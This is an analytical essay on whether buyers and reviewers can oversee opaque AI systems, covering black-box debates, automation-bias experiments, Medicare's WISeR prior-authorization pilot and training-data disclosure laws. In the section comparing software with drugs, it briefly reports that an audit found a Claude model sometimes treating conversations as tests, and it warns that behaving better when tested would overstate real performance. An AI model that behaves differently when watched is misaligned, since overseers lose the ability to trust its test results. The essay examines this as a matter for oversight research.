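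Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

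London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. If hospitals turn down an accurate system because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed. London recommends that hospitals use a black box only for specific tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, compare it with existing practice in prospective trials, and keep checking it as conditions change.

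This is a good argument for using a system, but overseeing one also requires finding out where it fails. If a drug helps 70 of every 100 patients, a doctor cannot tell from the trial which 30 it will fail, and finds out by seeing the patient again. Likewise, the head of the unit cannot tell from the fraud score's overall record which high-scoring families are honest. The record becomes useful for oversight when someone breaks it down by group, as with the families who had moved three times in a year. London's argument therefore works against premise 2 wherever a buyer can collect and compare outcomes.

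Outcomes can mislead, as in a case London discusses. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana's team therefore preferred a less accurate model with readable weights, which let them correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose, deciding who needs intensive care.

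London's diagnosis is correct, but someone has to notice the problem before they can act on it. A test on past records would have confirmed the network's prediction, because patients with asthma had died less often. The harm would have appeared only after a hospital began treating them as low-risk. A tester with black-box access could have found the problem earlier by entering the same patient with and without asthma and seeing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But the tester would have had to think of testing asthma, whereas anyone reading a short list of weights would come across it.

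### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma make a more general case for trusting systems whose workings nobody can follow. They begin by questioning the tools meant to explain such systems. Suppose A is an opaque program that classifies skin lesions, and P is a second program that explains A's answers in terms of a mole's size, shape and colour. P gives the doctor an attractive explanation, but P is also opaque, so the doctor needs a reason to believe that the explanation matches what A does. A third program to explain P would have the same problem.

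Their alternative is computational reliabilism. According to this theory, someone is justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. If T stands for "the next set of results is trustworthy", the theory holds that

Pr(T | reliable process) > Pr(T | unreliable process that was right before by luck)

Few people would dispute the inequality itself. The difficulty is in showing that a given system belongs on the left-hand side, and Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence for this from earlier work on computer simulations:

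- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or only a quirk of how its makers set it up
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field.

None of these requires a buyer to look inside the system, but in practice the vendor holds much of the evidence. The county has its own investigators' judgement and, after a year or two, its own record of results, but it depends on the vendor's account of the tests done before purchase. It also cannot simply rely on a record from elsewhere because, as Durán and Jongsma note, a system's reliability varies between institutions. They mention Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre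 and a hospital in Copenhagen.

They also hold that having good reason to believe a result is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first. Similarly, the head of the fraud unit could accept that a score of 87 is sound and still decide to wait a month before investigating a family that has just lost its home.

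Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent. They present their theory as doing without transparency, but elsewhere in the same article they call transparency necessary for establishing a system's reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) return to the stronger position that nobody needs to look inside the algorithm, and add that their list of evidence can grow. They still require doctors, at a minimum, to understand the input data and its quality and to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. A buyer can meet a similar standard. The head of the fraud unit, for example, can find out that half the income figures are a year old without knowing anything about the model.

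### The case for models that people can read

Rudin distrusts explanation tools as much as Durán and Jongsma do. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs correctly may give the wrong reasons. In US data, criminal history and age are correlated with race, so an explanation could use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it. Rudin believes journalists at ProPublica made this mistake when they analysed COMPAS.

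Rudin's solution is to use models that need no separate explanation. An algorithm called CORELS produced one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- someone with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

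With so many factors, mistakes in filling in the form become a serious problem. If a clerk has a 1% chance of getting each of 130 entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. An overseer can check two or three facts about a defendant much more easily. Rudin also notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges must take that into account themselves, and many may not know this. A judge who doesn't know what a score leaves out cannot tell when to depart from it, which supports premise 2. However, the vendor could tell judges about this omission in a single sentence.

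London objects to simpler models on the grounds that they are less accurate and so lead to more deaths. Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could read the models, they found and corrected errors in the data, and their most accurate predictors were simple ones. London's objection does not apply to tasks where Rudin is right, because choosing a readable model for them does not mean fewer correct diagnoses.

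The disagreement is therefore partly about which tasks are like this. Durán and Jongsma suspect that making AI interpretable may defeat the purpose of having it. This is more plausible for images and free text than for tables. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. The county has both tables and free text. A short list of rules might do as well as the vendor's model on income and household size, but it could not read a caseworker's notes. The vendor could combine the two by feeding the language model's ratings of the notes into a readable score. The head of the unit would then see how much a rating had added to a family's score, but not how the model had produced the rating.

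Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A buyer could ask for that comparison without any new law. If the vendor has never made it, the buyer cannot tell whether the black box is more accurate than a model it could inspect.

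A readable model can still mislead people. London warns that people who see a plausible weight may assume it reflects a cause and use the model for purposes that nobody has tested. Rudin gives good reasons to prefer readable models, but does not show that an overseer always needs one.

### How software differs from aspirin

Véliz and colleagues object to the comparison between algorithms and drugs. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they take in new information. People also decide how an algorithm works, whereas the way aspirin works is a fact of nature.

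The first difference matters most when a vendor can update the product after the sale. A 1990 trial of aspirin tested the same substance that doctors prescribe now, but last year's results for a fraud score may come from a model that the vendor has since replaced. To deal with this, a buyer can insist on a fixed version or run open weights on its own machines, and repeat its tests whenever it accepts a new version.

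Freezing a model's version does not keep it accurate if the setting in which it is used changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to predict a higher risk of severe cancer for people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the algorithm now overestimates the danger. Some patients have unnecessary operations, and nobody notices, because a patient whose tumour would never have caused harm looks like a patient whom the operation cured. They think that only randomised trials could expose this. The error doesn't depend on any change to the software, so a frozen model could make it too.

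London's recommendation of continued checking partly answers this problem, which drugs share, since bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Checking works if it can detect the error. When the fraud score wrongly flags an honest family, investigators open the file and usually find nothing, so the county learns of the mistake. To find the frauds the score misses, the county would have to open some low-scoring files at random.

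Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, a language model may also behave differently when it is tested. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found signs that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so. If a model behaves better when it does this, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. This is probably a small worry for a model that rates caseworkers' notes, and the county can reduce it by judging the score on live cases. It is more serious for AI agents that act on their own, because one unusual action could do great damage before any record of results exists.

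Good results can also hide a choice of values. Véliz and colleagues describe a system that recommends chemotherapy without showing how it weighs a longer life against pain. The county's vendor might have labelled every overpayment as fraud, including those caused by an honest mistake on a form. If the county's investigators used the same definition, the score would look accurate year after year. The head of the unit would need to know one thing about how the vendor made the system, which is what the labels meant, but the vendor could explain that in a paragraph.

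Premise 2 is therefore too strong as the sceptic states it. An overseer can often tell when a system is wrong from recent evidence of how it performs on cases like those it now handles, even if nobody can explain the model. But for this to work, the deployer must learn the outcomes, someone must compare the right groups, and the labels must mean what the deployer thinks they mean. Where the county lacks results, as it does for the files it never opens, it depends much more on knowing which factors the score uses and which cases the vendor trained the model on.

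## Whether seeing inside helps the person who reviews outputs

Premise 2 implies that the head of the fraud unit would catch more errors if the vendor revealed every factor and weight behind a score. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same predictions with and without a view of the model, and making sure some were wrong.

### Apartment prices and chest X-rays

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The experiments had 3,800 participants in total.

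Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it better, as shown by their more accurate guesses of its predictions, but they followed its advice no more closely than anyone else. One test apartment had an unusual layout, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected less of this mistake than people who could not. The researchers explain this as information overload, in which someone busy reading weights pays less attention to the apartment. The participants were members of the public, and a statistician might use the weights better, but many overseers are not statisticians either.

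Doctors did little better with a different kind of explanation. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for a diagnosis. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. When some then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Others saw the same biased predictions with a picture of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. These areas had nothing to do with the disease, which should have revealed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

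Automation bias affects experienced people too. The EDPS cites an experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they were still right in only about 46% of those cases, compared with about 82% when it was right.

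### Explanations from chatbots

Those experiments used models that produce a number or a category. A language model can also write a fluent paragraph in support of its answer, and newer experiments test how this affects the reader. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. People relied more on the chatbot's answers when they came with explanations, whether or not the answers were correct. They relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

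Training people to be critical does not seem to be enough. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received sound advice. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the first group. The trial was small, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result reflects how the doctors handled bad advice rather than the quality of one chatbot. There is no obvious reason why a newer model would change it.

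Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, easy-to-follow explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In easy mazes they made no difference, because people could easily check the answer without them.

This suggests that the kind of information matters more than how much of the model it reveals. "Weight on change of address: 0.3" gives the head of the fraud unit nothing to check, whereas they can check "This score assumes that the household still receives wages from the bakery" against a payslip. A vendor could provide that second line without disclosing any weights, as long as it accurately describes what the model did.

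### Call screeners who met faulty scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a case in which people caught errors without seeing inside the model. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, and a model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the model, a software fault miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff saw some incorrect scores. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

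Screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records. Because this was real work by experienced staff rather than an online exercise, it is some of the best evidence against premise 2. But a "wrong" score here was one that differed from the score the model would have given with correct inputs, not necessarily one that was wrong about the child. Staff could also compare the inputs with the records, whereas a mistake in what the model had learned might have been much harder to spot.

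### How good a reviewer has to be

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make the results worse, because reviewers also overturn correct results. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors, which corrects 20 and leaves 30. The reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 correct results, which adds 28.5 errors on average and raises the total from 50 to 58.5.

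The general condition takes three quantities:

- e is the share of all cases that the tool gets wrong
- h is the reviewer's hit rate, the share of those wrong results that they correct
- f is the reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of correct results that they overturn.

For N cases, the tool alone makes Ne errors. After review there are

Ne(1 − h) + N(1 − e)f

errors, the first term being the ones the reviewer missed and the second the ones the reviewer added. Review helps only if this is less than Ne. Subtracting Ne(1 − h) from both sides and dividing by N gives

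h × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285, so review does harm. To break even, the reviewer could overturn no more than about 2.1% of the correct results.

Solving for e instead shows that review helps only when e is greater than f/(h + f), which is about 7% for this reviewer. In the imagined test of the fraud unit, the head overrode 60% of wrong scores and 10% of correct ones, so the tool would have to be wrong more than 14% of the time for the head to improve on it.

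| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors after a reviewer with h = 0.4 and f = 0.03 | Errors after the head of the fraud unit (h = 0.6, f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 160 |
| 50 | 58.5 | 115 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 103 |

The same person can therefore improve the results of a poor tool and worsen those of a good one. The table assumes that h and f stay the same as the tool improves, but people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, which would lower both.

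Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. If the tool's mistakes do more harm than the reviewer's, each side of the condition needs a weight for the harm. In the example, review would be worthwhile if an error by the tool were at least 28.5/20, or about 1.4, times as bad as an error by the reviewer. A missed cancer could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan.

The calculation also gives a reason to review selectively. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors fall in a group of 100 cases, such as families who have moved three times in a year. If the reviewer looks only at that group, with the same h and f, they correct 12 errors and add about 2, so the total falls from 50 to about 40.

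Explanations affect the condition by changing h and f. If an explanation makes people trust the tool more, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, both may fall. Suppose h drops from 0.4 to 0.3 and f from 0.03 to 0.01. The total is then 44.5 errors, fewer than with the tool alone, but 35 of the tool's own errors get through instead of 30. A county that cares only about the total should welcome this change. But if those errors keep falling on the same families, the county may prefer the more sceptical reviewer.

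*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to bring gains when the people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. AI systems have improved a great deal since these experiments, so adding a reviewer probably now lowers average accuracy in more workplaces. But few of the experiments tested other parts of an overseer's job, such as stopping a system that has broken down.

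### Medicare's AI reviews

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, now has a reviewer involved in each refusal under a pilot called WISeR. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began the pilot in six states in January 2026. Doctors there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. CMS, the deployer, hired one vendor per state to review the requests with the help of AI. In Texas, where the vendor is Cohere Health, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after review by a physician, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

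Some accounts, including Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), trace these figures to government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS and released in October. Nonalgorithmic's account concludes that reviewers reversed more than half of what the machine did not approve. But PYMNTS had published the figures in June, crediting Washington Post Intelligence. They are press figures about one vendor, and Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) warns that they cover one state for a limited period.

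Of every 1,000 requests, 620 were approved at first, and physicians then approved 220 of the remaining 380, or 58%. This shows that the physicians did not just confirm what the system left undecided or refused. But the system may only have been passing on cases it could not settle, so the 220 approvals were not necessarily corrections of errors. Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, says its technology can approve requests but never deny them, and that every case that is not an instant "yes" goes to a clinician. If Cohere's system works the same way, the 58% measures how cautious it is about approving. Requesting doctors may also have sent in missing paperwork between the two stages.

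The figures also don't show whether the physicians were right. Suppose that 220 of the 380 requests met Medicare's rules and 160 did not. Careful physicians would approve exactly those 220. Physicians who approved 58% at random would also approve about 220, but about 93 of those would break the rules, and they would reject about 93 valid requests. Both groups would produce the same 84%. To estimate h and f, someone would have to establish the right answer for each request, including the 620 approved at the start, which may never have reached a physician. This kind of review cannot catch a mistaken approval, which costs Medicare money and exposes a patient to an unnecessary procedure.

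In Texas, physicians at Cohere review the cases, so the vendor checks its own system. CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, companies receive nothing for refusals overturned on appeal, which gives them some reason to be accurate. But a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to records that EFF (2026) published in September. A reviewer in such a company might have the knowledge and authority to override the system but little encouragement to do so.

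The October release is more than 800 pages long, according to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). It includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. CMS told the Washington company, Virtix Health, that providers had complained and that its denials followed patterns that raised questions. It also threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company, Innovaccer, which had missed two deadlines for its online portal.

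CMS could discover all of this from complaints, dates and decision letters, without inspecting any model, and it had the power to demand changes. That counts as oversight of the companies and supports the view that a buyer can notice some failures from outside. But late letters are much easier to notice than a wrong judgement about someone's spine. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that patients lost treatment they needed. EFF asked for any tests of the AI systems' accuracy and bias, but still describes the systems as largely unknown.

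Even basic counts from the programme are uncertain. EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, whereas Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, gives 5,944 for two companies, apparently from the same records. Approval rates can also mislead. Shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so a high approval rate in Ohio might not reflect any review. An engineer quoted in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claims that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no part. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for approvals, refusals and appeal rates in each state, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026). Appeal results would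 help, but they would cover only patients who appeal.

A *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett measured a different outcome, how often the targeted services were used. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that, relative to other states, use of spinal steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%. The pilot therefore seems to have changed how doctors treat patients. The study cannot show how many of the forgone procedures were wasteful, or whether the fall came from the AI, the clinicians or the nuisance of applying.

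### Does a reviewer make a bad tool respectable?

In a statement quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS responds to criticism of WISeR by saying that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, warned about this kind of defence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

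Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and made two objections. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, for the reasons that experiments on automation bias suggest. The second is that the policies themselves do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer, who had the least influence over the design. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

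The first objection is well supported as a claim about averages, but the Allegheny screeners are an important exception because they were doing the actual job. Green can accept such exceptions, since the proposal asks agencies to produce that kind of evidence. The second objection is harder to test. CMS cites its clinicians to defend the pilot, as Green would predict, but nobody knows whether it would have dropped the pilot without them.

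In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share many of Green's worries but point out that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a human. A person can also give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, slow a process down or keep it going when the software fails. A clinician who never improved WISeR's accuracy might still be worth having if a frightened patient's doctor could talk to the clinician. But an agency that wants a clinician for this purpose should say so rather than present the clinician as a check on accuracy.

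The EDPS takes a middle position. It accepts that when a person follows a system's advice by habit, the decision is in effect automatic, and gives the example of police in Durham, England, who kept the final say over suspects but often followed a risk score. It therefore recommends that deployers treat a system as if it acted alone when staff rely heavily on it, and then provide effective oversight. This removes some of the false comfort that Green describes, because the deployer can no longer defend a weak tool by pointing to the person who approves its output.

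In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes moving more of the scrutiny to the tool. US courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and a significant change to a model would require a new process. Like Green's proposal, this would require the agency to produce evidence before anyone trusts the arrangement, though Caputo is much more hopeful about what AI could do for government. An audit of the tool alone would measure e but not h or f. CMS could estimate all three for WISeR by having independent doctors judge a random sample of requests, including approved ones, without seeing what the AI or the vendor's clinicians had decided.

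## What vendors can disclose about training data

Premise 4 of the sceptical argument is that a vendor's disclosures do not make up for what the buyer never saw. Training data are a natural place to test this premise because a learned model gets its weights from them. "What did you train it on?" covers at least five separate questions, and a vendor that can answer one of them in a sentence may have no answer to another.

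### What a buyer might ask

The simplest question is where the data came from. The county's vendor trained its fraud score on closed cases from other counties, so it could name those counties and give the dates of the cases. It might refuse, because a rival could then approach the same counties. The upstream developer's language model learned from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), many of them collected by crawlers, which are programs that copy text from websites. That developer could name its largest sources but could hardly list every page. Developers of older models may not have complete records. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lets developers omit required information about models released before August 2025 if it is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve and they explain why.

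A buyer may also want to know whether the vendor obtained the data lawfully. The vendor could show the agreements under which the counties shared their files. For text from the web, a developer may not know, because copyright lawsuits are ongoing. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that these suits also discourage developers from being open about training data. Anthropic settled one of them for $1.5 billion, and a list of sources could help another plaintiff. The answer matters to the county as a customer, but a fraud score can be bad even when the data behind it was properly licensed.

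Knowing whom the data represent is usually more useful for oversight. The vendor could count the households in its cases by size, language and main source of income, if the files record these things. The files may not record disability or ethnicity, in which case the vendor cannot count households by them. Privacy also limits the detail a vendor can disclose. A table showing a confirmed fraud by one Somali-speaking family of nine in a small county would identify that family to its neighbours. The vendor can avoid this by merging small groups. The upstream developer cannot offer a comparable count because web pages seldom record who wrote them.

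The vendor could also explain how people labelled and filtered the data, including which cases it dropped and what it counted as fraud, although it may not know how each county's investigators reached their conclusions. Developers of language models also pay people to write and grade answers, and the instructions they give these workers affect what the model learns to treat as a good answer. A developer may regard those instructions as part of its competitive advantage.

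Even if the vendor has lost its records, it can say whether it will train on the county's own files, because that concerns future use. It could promise in the contract not to do so, but the promise would cover only the vendor. The vendor sends the caseworkers' notes to an upstream developer, which has its own terms. The county would need to know that this developer exists, and most of the vendors in DataGrail's review did not disclose their upstream developers.

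### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored the companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. The latest edition of their index, from December 2025, has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. To earn the point for licensed data, for example, a company must name its five largest sources. A company can also earn some points by saying that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it, which is useful to a buyer.

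The 13 companies scored 41 on average. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

Data was among the weakest areas. Companies earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and only 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 earned nothing for properties. A company can be open about where its data came from and still give buyers little idea of what is in it. AI21 Labs, for example, earned 92% for acquisition and nothing for properties. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. It was also the only company to let outsiders such as auditors examine the data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

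No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. A model trained on test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so a buyer needs to know something about the training data to interpret a developer's test results.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates how much companies changed. The researchers kept only 9 of the earlier indicators unchanged, adapted others to produce 36 more and wrote 55 new ones, often raising the standard. They also scored four companies for the first time. These averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. In 2024 every company wrote its own report on its practices, but in 2025 the researchers had to write six of the 13 and may have missed disclosures that a company would have pointed out.

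Some of the decline is probably real. AI21 Labs published the energy used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Only 30% of the companies that researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation between developers to choice. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, so neither the law nor the market makes such openness impossible. This is a fair reply to a developer that says it cannot disclose anything, but a weaker one to a developer that says disclosure would cost it too much. IBM put the total cost of one Granite model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on its data may have more to lose.

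The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points for resources as the others, which could mean that business customers ask harder questions. The gap could also be a coincidence, since there are only four such companies and one of them is IBM. But one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency is not appropriate for a company focused on business customers.

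The index measures only what companies tell the public, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. It also assessed the main models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since surpassed. The scores are therefore better evidence of companies' disclosure habits than of what a buyer can learn about a model on sale today.

### The EU's public summary

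Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any company that releases a general-purpose model in the EU, including one that releases its weights for free, to publish a summary of the content used for training. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

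Companies have to fill in the Commission's template, which requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

- For public datasets, they must name every large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type.
- For text and images from websites, they must list the top 10% of domain names, measured by the amount of content they took.
- For data licensed from rights holders, they need only tick a box and indicate whether it is text, images, video or audio.

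Companies also report the total amount of training text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have learned from 10,000 times as much text as another. Companies do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The Commission says it set these limits to protect trade secrets.

The summary is meant partly to help companies that build on a model, such as the county's vendor, judge how diverse its training data are so that they can guard against discrimination. The vendor would find the data's languages in the summary, but the model's developer need not describe regional or demographic features unless that information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

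Developers largely ignored the rule for the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that may not have been meant as a summary. The paper grades all five on 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Microsoft's only answer to whether it had used public data to train the model was that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

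*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. The argument is persuasive about the effort required, but a small open project may have fewer secrets to protect and fewer lawsuits to worry about.

A buyer may learn little from a summary with a high grade. Bria AI, which makes an image model, got an A for usefulness. It trained the model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data, so Bria could complete the form properly without saying whom the pictures show. The summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, got a C+, but the model's developers used an optional field to explain that their data cover Polish and EU law and administration, and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Many buyers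 would want this kind of detail, such as a Polish job centre choosing a model to read letters.

Bielik also shows what happens when the developer of the original model publishes no summary of its training data. Bielik's Polish developers fine-tuned a Mistral model, meaning they trained it further on their own data. A company that modifies a model this way has to report only the data it added and name the original model. Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral, so at that point readers could find out what data the Polish developers had added but not what the original model had been trained on.

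More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that some developers had published summaries for only some of their models. OpenAI, for example, had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned the sources at issue in current lawsuits over training data, as one would expect if fear of litigation deters developers from disclosing them.

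The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. The county's vendor could use it if the vendor operated in the EU. However, the Commission's notice says that the office will not check whether a developer used particular works. The office can establish that a summary is missing or incomplete much more easily than it can establish that one is false.

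### California's AB 2013

Since January 2026, AB 2013 has applied to developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) if people in California can use their systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics on which developers must publish a "high-level" summary. The two laws overlap, but neither covers everything a buyer might ask.

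| Buyer's question | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Large public datasets and the main websites; little about licensed data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Did the developer obtain them lawfully? | How it respected rights holders who opted out | Whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include protected works |
| Whom do they represent? | Languages; regional or demographic features where practicable | Kinds of data and number of data points, but no breakdown of people |
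| How did people label and filter them? | A short description of human-labelled data; how the developer removed illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Will the developer train on the buyer's data? | Whether it has trained on users' data, but not a customer's data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose | Whether the data include personal or consumer information, and whether collection continues |

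Companies have complied with California's AB 2013 in very general terms. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic (AI-generated) data. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, an entry on Model Republic, complains that Anthropic's disclosure seems "maximally vague". The law gives companies room for this. It requires a "high-level" summary of the data but does not define "high-level", as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025).

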